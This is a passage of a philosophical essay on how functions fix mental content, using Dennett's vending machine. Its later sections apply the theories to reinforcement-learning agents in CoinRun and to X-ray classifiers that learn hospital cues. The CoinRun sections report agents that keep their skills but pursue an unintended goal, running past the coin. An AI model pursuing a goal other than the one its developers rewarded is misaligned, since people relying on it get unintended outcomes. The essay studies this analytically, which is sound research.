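Giving the machine a memory of its past doesn't seem to make a difference. Dennett imagines a counter that stands at 1,435,792 after the ten years. Nobody resets it before the flight, so the first balboa adds one to a total made up of quarters. But the mechanism would treat the balboa the same way if somebody had set the counter to zero, and then only its history would distinguish the machine from one that the Panamanian government had ordered specially.

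Dennett's answer, which he also attributes to Millikan, depends on whether somebody chose the machine for the new job, not on the length of its record. If the holder of Panama's Pepsi-Cola franchise picked it because it can detect quarter-balboas, detecting them is its function from the start, and it is right about the first one it accepts. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing. Once someone who can put the machine to work notices that it is useful, its later acceptances mean *quarter-balboa*.

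A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping. Likewise, a machine that arrived by mistake, and that nobody has given a new job, should still have the function of detecting US quarters. Its first acceptance would then misrepresent the balboa as a US quarter, so it isn't obvious why that acceptance would mean nothing.

Later in the same essay, Dennett gives the owner's choice less authority. The owner may be a fool, and the choice itself needs interpreting, since it is just "one more event in the life-history of the device". Someone who sets out to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight, and knowing the maker's intention doesn't tell us what the object will be good for. Dennett thinks we often do better to look at what a thing does well. So the owner's choice gives us a good reason to describe the machine as a balboa detector, but in Dennett's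 view no deeper fact makes this the one true description.

### Jones and the schmorses

Few philosophers would object to this account of a vending machine. They disagree about whether it also applies to people.

In philosophy, *intentionality* means aboutness, and it covers much more than intending to do something. A shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. On one view, people's thoughts have *original* intentionality, meaning that their aboutness doesn't come from anyone or anything else. Dennett attributes this view to Fodor, Dretske, Burge and the philosophers John Searle and Saul Kripke. He realized how deep the disagreement was when he suggested discussing a vending machine that accepts a slug as a simple case of misrepresentation. Fodor replied that the case was irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality.

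Dennett gives a human version of the move to Panama. Jones looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. He is then moved to a planet exactly like Earth except that it has schmorses instead of horses, and only trained biologists with special equipment could tell them apart. When Jones sees a schmorse there, he may falsely believe that it is a horse, or he may truly believe, for the first time, that he is seeing a schmorse. People who accept original intentionality hold that there is a fact about which belief he has, however hard it may be to discover. They may also allow that the move has confused him so badly that he has neither. Dennett thinks that Jones is in the same position as the machine, and that once we know his history and his situation, there is nothing more to find out.

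The opposing view fits the way our own thoughts seem to us. Kripke finds it bizarre to suggest that we lack direct access to whether we mean *plus* by "plus". Burge points out that psychologists successfully explain what people do by attributing definite contents to their mental states. He sees no good reason to treat those contents as a convenient fiction.

Dennett replies with a story about a robot. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, so you arrange to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. You build a robot that can carry the capsule away from danger and find new sources of energy. Because you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans, learn from its mistakes and form alliances with other robots. It may even take up projects that harm you. On the opposing view, its states still have only derived intentionality, because you built it to serve your purposes. Dennett argues that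 the same reasoning would make our own intentionality derived, since we are what the biologist Richard Dawkins calls "survival machines", built by natural selection to preserve genes.

One could answer that the two origins are too different, because the robot's builder has thoughts that can give the robot's states their content, whereas genes have none. Dennett accepts that natural selection represents nothing, but argues that it can still favour a design for one reason rather than another, as it favoured hearts for pumping blood, and that this is enough to give a part a purpose. Dretske told Dennett that a robot like this could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it couldn't have any when first switched on.

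Thoughts could have definite contents even if all intentionality is derived. A shopping list's content is derived, and there is usually no doubt about what is on it. Dennett needs the further claim that when two accounts of a thing's function have equally good support, there is no fact about which is right. He imagines a tribe who use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes. The only such gas they have met is methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene and they call it "glug", they are wrong if the word means *methane* but right if it means *gaseous hydrocarbon*. Nothing they have said or done favours either meaning, so Dennett concludes that there is no fact about which one the word has.

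### Millikan's reply to Dennett

In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan agrees with Dennett that natural selection is the key to what our thoughts mean, but she denies that this makes their contents indeterminate in general.

Dennett's view owes much to the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. They held that we have to interpret a person's beliefs and desires together, and that several complete interpretations may fit equally well. This kind of indeterminacy is *holistic*, because how we interpret one belief affects how we should interpret the others. Millikan argues that it can't carry over to natural selection, because selection has nothing like a network of beliefs connected by inference that we could reinterpret as a whole.

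She also warns against confusing what happened with what we can find out about it: "Indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history." If the franchise holder died without telling anyone why he had taken the American machine, we might never discover his reason, but he could still have had one.

Millikan accepts that some functions are indeterminate but thinks the problem is local. When a trait is passing from one function to another, selection usually favours it for both, and any indeterminacy is "temporary and uninteresting". She is more interested in cases where selection keeps pulling a trait in different directions. The peacock's tail, for example, is a compromise between flying and attracting mates. If a sense organ had to carry slightly different information for each of two purposes, its signals might have equivocal content.

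Thoughts can also become equivocal when a mechanism works in conditions it did not evolve for. Someone who has confused a pair of identical twins may have a single thought of two people. If Jones stayed on the other planet and kept calling schmorses "horses", we could likewise say that he has one thought of two kinds of animal. Millikan would still count this as a fact about him. On her view, a realist about content only has to hold that there is a fact about which states have a definite content, not that every state has one.

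Her distinction between history and evidence works well for the franchise holder, but less well for the marsh tribe. Methane is the only gaseous hydrocarbon in the tribe's history, so knowing every detail of that history would not settle what "glug" means. Millikan herself thinks there may be no principled way to decide whether the frog's signal means *fly*, *nutrition* or something about particular proteins. So she and Dennett differ mainly over how common and how serious such cases are. Whether a transition is uninteresting also depends on what we want to know. It may be a brief part of a species' history, but it may be the period that matters most to the owner of a machine or to a hospital that puts an AI system to a new use.

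### Selection in the recent past

To say when the transition ends, we need to know which period determines a thing's function. The usual view is that past selection determines function, but that leaves open how far back to look.

Larry Wright held that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes a counterexample based on Christopher Boorse's work. A small rock in a stream holds up a larger rock, and the current would wash the small rock away if it were not holding up the larger one. Under Wright's definition, the small rock's function is therefore to hold up the larger one. Millikan avoided this result by giving functions only to things, such as hearts, that belong to a line of copies that has undergone selection.

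Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths also counted only recent selection. On their *modern-history* account, a trait's function is the effect that led selection to maintain it recently. Godfrey-Smith wanted to explain why biologists distinguish a trait's function from its evolutionary origin. He held that the origin explains why the trait first spread, and the function explains why it has lasted. The two can differ, as with the penguin's flipper.

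A single vending machine isn't part of a line of copies, so suppose instead that a Panamanian company imports a hundred used American machines of several models without testing them. At the end of each year, it scraps the models that reject too many balboas and orders copies of the rest. During the first year, none of the machines is there because it accepts balboas. The modern-history account therefore implies that their function is still to detect US quarters, and that they misrepresent every balboa they accept, however many drinks they sell. After the first scrapping, the remaining models are there because they accept balboas, so detecting balboas becomes their function. If the recent past also includes their years in the United States, they may have both functions for a while.

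If the company had tested the machines with balboas and imported only those that passed, it would have selected them for detecting balboas before moving them. Accepting a balboa would then have been correct from the first day, as on Dennett's account.

Modern-history views face a difficulty because selection needs differences to work on. *The Continuing Usefulness Account of Proper Function* points out that many traits with obvious functions may not have been under recent selection for them. Every member of the population may have the same version of the trait, or selection may have kept it because of some other effect. Similarly, if all hundred machines were the same model and accepted balboas equally well, the company would have no reason to scrap any. Even after twenty years of selling drinks for balboas, the machines would not have undergone selection for accepting them.

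The paper's own account allows the selection to have happened long ago and gives weight to whether the trait has stayed useful. Traits that no longer vary can therefore still have functions. But the account doesn't help with the identical machines, because nobody ever selected them for accepting balboas.

### Present use

Cummins developed the main rival to the selection accounts. He holds that a part's function is its contribution to a larger system. The machines in Panama earn money by accepting balboas, so on this account that is their function from the first sale, whether somebody chose them for the job or they arrived by mistake.

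Godfrey-Smith thinks we can still identify a broken part on this account, by comparing it with other parts of its type. A jammed machine is faulty because it can't do what the other machines do for the business. But this comparison doesn't explain why a working machine is wrong about a slug, since all the others would accept the slug too. We would have to add that accepting coins contributes to the business by bringing in money, and accepting slugs doesn't.

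A more serious worry is that an account based on present use can't distinguish a function from a lucky benefit. Godfrey-Smith uses an example about fruit flies from the biologist Richard Levins. Heat makes the flies develop faster and end up smaller as adults, an unavoidable effect of their metabolism. Larger flies survive better in dry air. Where one Middle Eastern population lives, the hot places are humid and the cool places are dry, so the flies grow large where they need to. Around Puerto Rico the hot places are dry, so the same effect makes the flies small where they need to be large.

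Godfrey-Smith denies that the metabolism of the Middle Eastern flies has the function of adjusting their size to the humidity. This adjustment is useful to the flies, but it would happen even if it weren't. On Cummins's account, the metabolism could have this function in the Middle East, though not around Puerto Rico. Godfrey-Smith accepts both notions of function because Cummins's explains how a system does something, while Wright's explains why a part is there.

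The two notions of function are a problem for anyone who thinks functions determine content, because they may give one state two different contents. If present use determined content, it would also be hard for a useful state to stay false for long. For example, if a machine were sent to Panama by mistake, its state would correctly represent balboas as soon as the machine sold a drink for one.

### Future correction

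In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) proposes that what a state represents depends on how the system would correct it. The theory applies to systems that learn by predicting what they will sense next. Buckner's example is an animal that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck.

1. The animal's "duck" state leads it to expect other things that it has learned to associate with ducks, such as feathers and quacking.
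2. The decoy doesn't quack, so the prediction fails.
3. The animal changes the weight that it gives to different signs, perhaps relying more on quacking and less on shape.
4. Changes that reduce later prediction errors tend to last. Over time, the state comes to track a group of features that regularly occur together in the animal's surroundings.

The state's content is whatever property this process makes it likely to track better in that environment, if the state changes at all. The state has that content even if its tracking never improves. The animal can notice an error without knowing what the state represents, because it only compares what it expected with what it senses.

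Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and said, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers. If her concept covered everything she couldn't distinguish from a cat, she would have been right. But children usually learn the difference once they discover the mistake, so on Buckner's theory her concept already meant *cat*, and she was wrong.

The theory can also suggest experiments. Ravens hide food more carefully when another raven is watching, but they might be responding only to the direction of the other bird's gaze. Buckner reports that he and two colleagues taught ravens to spy on a person's hidden food through a peephole. When the ravens later hid their own food beside an open peephole, with recorded sounds of another raven coming from the next room, they behaved as if a bird were watching them, although there was no gaze to respond to.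 Buckner concludes that the ravens had represented *seeing* all along, even before they learned about peepholes. The experiment shows that ravens can connect a new cue with an old one. It gives less support to "all along", because one could say that the content changed when they learned the new cue. Opponents made the same reply to Dretske.

An ordinary two-bitser never learns, so it has no content of this kind and can't be mistaken in Buckner's sense in either country. He draws the same conclusion about frogs that keep snapping at pellets whatever happens, though he allows that they may have simpler kinds of content. Having an engineer tell the machine about each mistake wouldn't help, because the engineer would already have to know what Q was supposed to represent, which is what the theory is meant to explain.

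To apply the theory, we can give the machine a camera. After accepting a coin, the machine predicts what the camera will show on the coin's face and adjusts its mechanism if the prediction is wrong. In the United States, this process would make Q track US quarters more closely, so Q means *US quarter*. In Panama, the same process might make Q track balboas. If that is the most likely result, then Q already means *quarter-balboa* when the machine arrives. The first balboa would cause a prediction error because the camera would show an unexpected face, but Q would still be true.

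This is consistent with Buckner's view, since he accepts that a system's error signals are imperfect. But it means that moving the machine to Panama can change what Q represents before the machine receives any new coins. The machine might also learn to sort the two coins into separate states, or it might treat them alike because distinguishing them wasn't useful. The theory gives Q a definite content only if one course of learning is much more likely than the others.

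### The same coin on four dates

We can compare what the accounts imply when one of the hundred machines that the Panamanian company imported without testing accepts a quarter-balboa. For Buckner's theory, we assume in the table that the machine also has the camera and that learning in Panama would make Q track balboas.

| When the balboa goes in | Selection in the recent past | Present use | Future correction |
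|---|---|---|---|
| The day before the move | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| The first day in Panama | wrong | correct | correct |
| Just after the first scrapping | correct | correct | correct |
| Ten years later | correct | correct | correct |

The result for a US quarter is the opposite in each case, except that both coins may count as correct under the modern-history account just after the first scrapping.

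The accounts disagree only about the first year. Calling the machine wrong during that year can be useful, even though its owner is happy and its customers get their drinks. The machine does not check the design on a coin because its makers expected it to work in a country where weight and size were usually enough to identify a quarter. It accepts balboas only because they happen to match quarters. Saying that the machine is taking balboas for quarters reminds us of these facts, which would matter if Panama changed the weight of its coins. If we want to know only how the company makes money, we can just as well say that the machine detects balboas.

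### Errors that last

On all three accounts, the machine is eventually right about balboas. Mendelovici thinks a theory of content shouldn't guarantee this kind of result. She argues that a state might be wrong in the same way forever and still be useful, which she calls *reliable misrepresentation*. She compares it to an aptitude test that gives a student the same score every time but doesn't measure aptitude.

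Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, sets out three conditions for such a case: a state R represents a property P, the organism is wrong whenever it uses R to attribute P to something, and it makes this error reliably in the same sort of circumstances.

Her main example is again the possibility that nothing is really coloured. Ripe tomatoes would still look red every time, because their surfaces reflect light in a certain way. Our experiences of red would be false, but we could use them to find our car in a car park because they were consistent.

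She argues that theories based on past selection can't allow for this. Suppose R represents P but occurs with a different property, Q, and that this is useful to us. If our ancestors lived in similar conditions, it was probably useful to them too. Selection would then have favoured R because it occurred with Q. But on these theories, that would make Q the content of R, so R would be true after all.

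A theory of this kind can allow the error if conditions have changed. Perhaps R occurred with P when selection favoured it, and Q has since replaced P, as balboas replaced quarters. For colour, this would mean our ancestors lived among coloured objects and the colours later disappeared. We would now be wrong about colours, because our experiences would respond only to how surfaces reflect light. After enough further selection, our descendants' experiences would represent how surfaces reflect light, and would be true. Mendelovici finds this a contrived way to allow error. If colour experiences are false, they have presumably always been false, including in the conditions that gave them their content.

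She gives two reasons why a theory should allow for this possibility. First, it could help to explain behaviour. We can recognise a dictionary in the dark by how heavy it feels, but we may wrongly infer that it would be just as hard to lift on the moon. Perhaps our experience represents heaviness as a property of the book itself, although what we detect also depends on the Earth's gravity. This would explain both the success and the mistake. Second, a theory of content shouldn't tell us whether colours exist. If useful experiences of red must represent something real, we could conclude that redness exists without examining any red objects.

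Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that theories based on selection allow for more error than this suggests. A toad that grows up in a laboratory and eats only nutritious pellets is wrong about every meal. If flies became extinct, all toads would be wrong, possibly for centuries, until selection changed what their state represented. These theories exclude only the case in which selection favours a state because of Q while the state continues to represent P. Artiga thinks that this exclusion just restates what the theories claim, so it can't count as an objection to them.

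Artiga also denies that the theory lets us prove that colours exist by examining our own experience. He thinks we need scientific research to discover what our experiences represent, because their content depends on the history of selection. If they had never tracked anything, they wouldn't be representations at all, so they couldn't be false. This does not quite answer Mendelovici's example, in which colour experiences do track a property, the way surfaces reflect light. In that case, Artiga's theory implies that they represent this property and are usually true.

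Mendelovici answers that a theory can have an unacceptable consequence even if the consequence is obvious from the start. For example, a theory on which a person imagines something if and only if it is true implies that whatever the person imagines is true. We can object to this implication even though it only restates part of the theory.

She is right about that, but her objection depends on having evidence of what a state represents besides its history and its effects. We have no such evidence that the vending machine's Q still means *US quarter* after ten years of accepting balboas. Mendelovici thinks we do have such evidence for colour, because we can tell by introspection that we represent redness, and our inferences about coloured things provide further support. Artiga and Millikan deny that introspection has this authority. So does Dennett, who holds that if our minds are products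 of natural selection, we have no special authority over what our own thoughts mean.

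## A game-playing agent that ignored the coin

The engineers who built Dennett's drinks machine chose both its job and its mechanism, whereas people who train a neural network choose only the job and let training produce the mechanism. They may not learn what the mechanism responds to until the environment changes. A well-known example comes from a simple video game in which the player has to collect a coin.

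### Learning from reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes the process as a loop. At each step the system receives an observation of its environment and produces an action, which helps to determine the next observation. It also receives a reward, a number that may be zero, but is not told which action would have been best. An algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to reward, even many steps later, become more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions is the system's *policy*, and researchers call a system that learns this way an *agent*.

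### A coin at the end of every level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't practised on. The character starts at the far left of a level and the coin is at the far right, with obstacles in between. The agent is rewarded only for touching the coin. The level ends when the character gets the coin, dies or runs out of time.

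Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in new surroundings keeps its abilities but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

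An agent that ignores the coin will still often touch it, because the coin may lie in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels in which the coin had been moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a policy that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

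Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, which was how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even agents that had always found the coin at the end of the level hit it more often than this. Seeing the coin may therefore have influenced them somewhat, though not enough to make them reliably get it.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agents much better at getting moved coins, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20 per cent of each level could find coins anywhere.

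A little variety in training isn't always enough. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a small region near the corner helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

### Training that fits two goals

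In the original training levels, an agent whose only goal was to reach the end would have behaved just like one whose only goal was to get the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this situation. Training is ambiguous between two goals if, in every training condition, exactly the same policies do best by both.

To put this in symbols, let M be the environment and S the set of conditions available for training. Let U be the training goal and Ũ another goal, each of which gives outcomes a score. Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, for every condition σ in S,

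argmax_π E[U | π, M_σ] = argmax_π E[Ũ | π, M_σ].

Here M_σ is the environment under condition σ, E is the expected score, and argmax_π gives the set of policies π that maximize that score.

Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce an agent that pursues Ũ in new conditions and scores very badly on U. The proof assumes that training is ambiguous in this way, that the two goals diverge greatly in some other condition, and that training may produce any agent that does best in the training conditions. An agent that pursues Ũ everywhere does best in those conditions, so training may produce it. The proof doesn't show that training *will* produce such an agent.

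Like Fodor's argument about frogs and flies, the definition leaves out causes. In CoinRun, touching the coin, not reaching the wall, triggered the reward. Anyone who thinks functions depend on causes can therefore distinguish the two goals, even though the same behaviour served both.

If 2 per cent of the coins are away from the end, the training is no longer ambiguous, because running to the end isn't always the best way to get the coin. The maze shows that removing the ambiguity may not be enough in practice. The theorem applies to agents that do as well as possible, whereas a real agent can earn a lot of reward by going to roughly the right corner.

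Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm designed to find both goals. It compared the training record with unrewarded images from 50 of the new levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. Both were compatible with the training record, so a person had to choose the intended one. After brief further training on the coin reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels.

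### Which goal an agent picks up

When training is ambiguous, the outcome depends on what the network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. They call this goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines. The training did not determine whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

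In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Some learned to find one object, such as a red cross, and others learned to find one object and then a second. Brown and Young then tested every agent in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, including colours and shapes that no agent had trained on.

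The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B was

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the choices. In the remaining quarter, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice for 89.73 per cent of the pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike in the experiment with the yellow gem. Both teams used convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, so the type of network alone doesn't determine which cue an agent will use.

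Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which every feature has a value and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a fixed level. In an invented example, this level is 10 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 5 each. If the agent then trains on a black cross, the cross feature already provides 5, so black and cross gain 2.5 each. The agent ends up with red at 5, black at 2.5 and cross at 7.5. It would prefer a red ring to a black one, although black was part of its most recent goal.

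The full model also accounts for some features being easier to learn than others, and for training on one feature affecting another. It used ten values for each agent, whose network had 4.8 million parameters. Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage, and it then predicted the choices of agents trained in two. But the values summarise the agents' choices, and Brown and Young did not find them inside the networks. They also tested only one network design, in mazes.

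These leftover preferences matter for theories on which only recent selection gives a trait its function. In the invented example, reward in the second stage did nothing to maintain the agent's attraction to red. On a strict version of such a theory, going to red things is therefore no longer one of the agent's functions, even though the attraction still explains what the agent does.

### How training could confer functions

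Butlin argues that training can confer functions because, like natural selection, it preserves things for their effects. It keeps combinations of network weights that lead to good feedback and changes those that don't. A feature of the network then has the function of producing the effect that led training to preserve it.

Butlin holds that reinforcement learning also gives the whole system goals. An image classifier that learns from labelled pictures has parts with functions but no goals, because its answers don't affect its next inputs and its training doesn't account for any such effects. A reinforcement learner comes to favour actions for what they contribute to reward over a whole episode. It keeps its goals after training ends, because its history still explains its behaviour. The CoinRun agent was no longer learning when it encountered the moved coins, but on this view there was still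 something it was supposed to achieve.

Butlin doesn't discuss CoinRun, but the account seems to imply that the agent still had the right goal, which was to get the reward and therefore the coin, and failed to achieve it. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" for what an agent's behaviour appears to aim at, which in the test was moving right, so in their sense the agent competently pursued the wrong goal. These descriptions don't conflict, but only Butlin's uses the agent's own history to determine whether it went wrong.

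*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes instead that AI systems, as artefacts, get their functions from what people design, deploy or use them to do. A chatbot deployed to answer questions has that function even if its training task was predicting the next word. The function of a part of the system is what it contributes to that purpose, even if the engineers don't know about the part. Roman builders wanted concrete that would last in seawater. They didn't know about the mineral structures that made it last, but according to the paper, the minerals still had the function of forming those structures.

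The proposal suits engineers, who usually want to know why a system fails at the job they are using it for. But it makes what a network represents change with its users, as Dennett thought was true of the drinks machine. If somebody used the CoinRun agent to check whether levels could be completed, running past the coin would not be a failure. It is also unclear what Langosco and colleagues were using the agent for, since they built it to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation and it served that purpose very well.

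The proposal also does not settle what a part of the network represents. In the training levels, a part that responded to the end wall would have indicated both the wall and the coin beside it, and indicating either one would have helped the agent get the coin. Dretske had the same problem with the bacterium.

### Shea: explaining success and failure

Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) connects content to what a system reliably achieves. A *task function* is an outcome that the system produces robustly, from different starting points and in different conditions. A designer must also have intended the outcome, or it must have been stabilised by natural selection, learning from feedback or its contribution to an organism's survival. Learning stabilises an outcome when feedback from producing it in the past helps explain why the system still tends to produce it.

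Shea considers only past stabilisation. Almost any outcome might be stabilised in some possible future, and a future benefit can't explain why a system behaves as it does now. These are reasons to doubt forward-looking theories such as Buckner's, although Buckner narrows the possibilities by asking which course of learning is most likely.

A simplified example of Shea's is a cart that moves along a line to a charging point.

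1. Reaching the charging point is the cart's task function, because recharging there is what has kept the cart running.
2. One internal state varies with the cart's position, and another is set to the position of the charging point.
3. The cart subtracts one from the other, and the difference controls the speed of its wheels, which stop when the difference is zero.
4. The first state represents the cart's position, because its correlation with position helps to explain how this process gets the cart to the charging point.

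If noise disturbs the first state, the cart stops in the wrong place, and we can explain the failure by saying that the cart misrepresented where it was. According to Shea, the purpose of content is to explain success by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation.

Many correlations could appear in such an explanation. Shea counts only those with an *unmediated* role, meaning those that explain success without the help of a further correlation. A frog's visual signal correlates with little black things, but this explains how the frog gets fed only if we add that little black things tend to be food. The signal's correlation with nutritious flying objects explains it without that addition, so *nutritious flying object* is the better candidate for the signal's content. Shea accepts that some indeterminacy may remain, even in the cart.

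The CoinRun agent's task function is presumably getting the coin. The agent also ran to the right in every successful level, but Shea holds that stabilisation picks out the outcome that contributed directly. When a monkey reaches for a grape, getting the grape is the stabilised function, and moving its arm helps only because it leads to the grape.

Suppose the agent's network contains a state, W, that comes on when the end wall is in view and makes the character run ahead. W's correlation with the coin explains the agent's success directly, while its correlation with the wall explains it only if we add that the coin lies beside the wall. On Shea's account, W would therefore represent *coin ahead*. When someone moves the coin, W is false, which explains why the agent misses the coin.

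Shea also offers a practical test, which is to imagine strengthening each of a state's correlations and ask which change would most improve the system's performance. He recommends doing this for the conditions in which the behaviour was stabilised. In the CoinRun training levels, though, making W a better sign of the wall would also make it a better sign of the coin, so the test can't be used to choose between them. On levels with moved coins, strengthening the correlation with the coin would improve performance more, but those levels did not shape W.

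### A cause of reward that nothing responded to

The agent's network may contain no state like W, because it didn't need one. In training, the coin always lay to the right, so no state could make that more likely, and no state could carry the information, in the probabilistic sense, that the coin was to the right. A policy that simply moved right and dodged obstacles would have relied on the coin's position without representing it, just as a frog relies on gravity when it jumps. The distance to the coin did vary, and it was the same as the distance to the end of the level, so a state that tracked the distance to the end could have represented the distance to the coin.

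Even if W exists, the coin may never have caused it. Unlike water, which helps to produce the polarised light that attracts mayflies, the coin doesn't produce the wall. The program that generates the levels puts the coin and the wall side by side, so W would have tracked the coin through a common cause, as a barometer tracks storms.

The theories therefore disagree about this case. On a producer-based theory like Neander's, a state represents what is supposed to cause it, so W represents the wall and is true. On a consumer-based theory like Millikan's, W represents what had to be present for running ahead to succeed. That was the coin, so W is false. The closest comparison is the kimu, which escaped predators by climbing toward red, although the predators had no connection to the color.

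The coin helped shape the policy, because touching it triggered the reward that strengthened some actions over others. But if noticing the coin never earned the agent more reward than running to the end, there was little or no selection for noticing it. The coin can therefore explain why training preserved the policy even if the policy doesn't respond to it. People who say that the agent "wanted the coin and looked in the wrong place" are relying on the coin's role in the reward, while people who say that it "only ever wanted to go right" are relying on how little training selected for noticing the coin.

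### False about the coin, or right about something else

We can distinguish three accounts of what was happening inside the agent as it ran past the coin.

| Account | What happens when the coin moves | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A false representation of the coin | A state that stands for the coin comes on at the end wall, where there is no coin | The same state also responds to real coins wherever they are, and switching it on makes the character head for that place |
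| A correct representation that serves an unintended goal | States register the surroundings accurately, perhaps including the coin, and the policy uses them to go right | A state registers where the coin is, but altering it doesn't change the character's route |
| No representation of the coin | The policy goes right as usual | Removing the coin from an image changes nothing in the network that affects what the agent does |

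All three accounts predict that the agent will run past a moved coin, so the original test can't distinguish between them. Tests that only identify what the agent is pursuing can't either. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scored agents by both the intended and the unintended goal, on levels where the two required different behavior. The scores suggested that the agents could still pursue the unintended goal. This distinguishes a wrong goal from a lost ability, but an agent could pursue a wrong goal with or without false representations.

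In a further, more informative test, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the wall at the end of the level. If the wall had been the agent's goal, or its sign that the coin was there, the character should have stopped at the wall or turned back to it. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. This counts against W as the state that guides the agent.

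The system's *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come, is a better candidate for having a false state. The training method connects it to an *actor*, which chooses actions. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the critic predicts a large reward at a wall with no coin beside it, the prediction is wrong. The grounds for calling it wrong are unusually strong, because the critic was both designed and trained to predict reward.

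But this error doesn't explain why the agent missed the coin, because the critic guides the actor only during training. In the test with the passable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept going.

The critic's insensitivity to the coin also doesn't show that the actor was insensitive to it. Both use the same image-processing network, which might register the coin even if the critic doesn't use that information. Langosco and colleagues' maps of which pixels affected the critic gave the wall more weight than the coin, but sometimes highlighted the coin too. They did not study the actor in a similar way.

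Armstrong and colleagues' agent kept jumping at the wall instead of searching for the coin. A person who expected to find a coin there would look around, but Langosco and colleagues' agents had no memory of earlier frames, and an agent of that design couldn't notice that an expectation had failed. As with the mayflies that didn't leave the road, the missing behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what the state represented.

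A more direct experiment would compare the actor's internal activity on pairs of images that differ only in where the coin is. If some pattern of activity changed with the coin's position, researchers could copy that pattern from the processing of one image into the processing of the other and see whether the character changed course. The second step matters because, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out, larger networks have more chance correlations between their activity and any given property. The paper recommends finding out which later parts of the network use a state, and for what task.

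Such an experiment could show that the actor has a state that responds to coins and is sometimes wrong about them, that it registers the coin but doesn't use that information, or that it doesn't register the coin at all. If the experiment instead found a state that responded only to the wall, philosophers could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the state was false. On present evidence, the actor's behaviour fits a policy of moving right, and nobody has shown that it contains a state about the coin that could be wrong.

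## An X-ray classifier that learned the hospital

Unlike the CoinRun agent, programs that read chest X-rays have users, who want them to find disease. Several networks that seemed to detect pneumonia or COVID-19 turned out to rely partly on signs of where a scan came from. Their target was the disease, but one of their cues was how a hospital made and labelled its images. When researchers tested the networks on scans from another hospital, that cue no longer indicated the disease.

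Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* attributes the standard definition to Geirhos and colleagues, who described how deep networks tend to rely on rules that work on benchmark data but fail when conditions change.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. They tested the networks on new scans from both places and on scans from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai scans, but in only 1.2 per cent of the NIH scans and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana scans. Most of the Mount Sinai scans came from portable machines,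 which staff used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department.

The researchers measured performance by the *AUC*, the chance that a network gives a random scan with pneumonia a higher score than a random scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on data from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new scans from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on the Indiana scans. A rule that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, reached 0.861 on the two hospitals' scans.

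To see how such a rule can score so well, suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 scans each. Hospital A's scans include 300 cases of pneumonia, and hospital B's include 20. Each hospital stamps its own mark on its scans, and the rule predicts pneumonia for every scan with A's mark.

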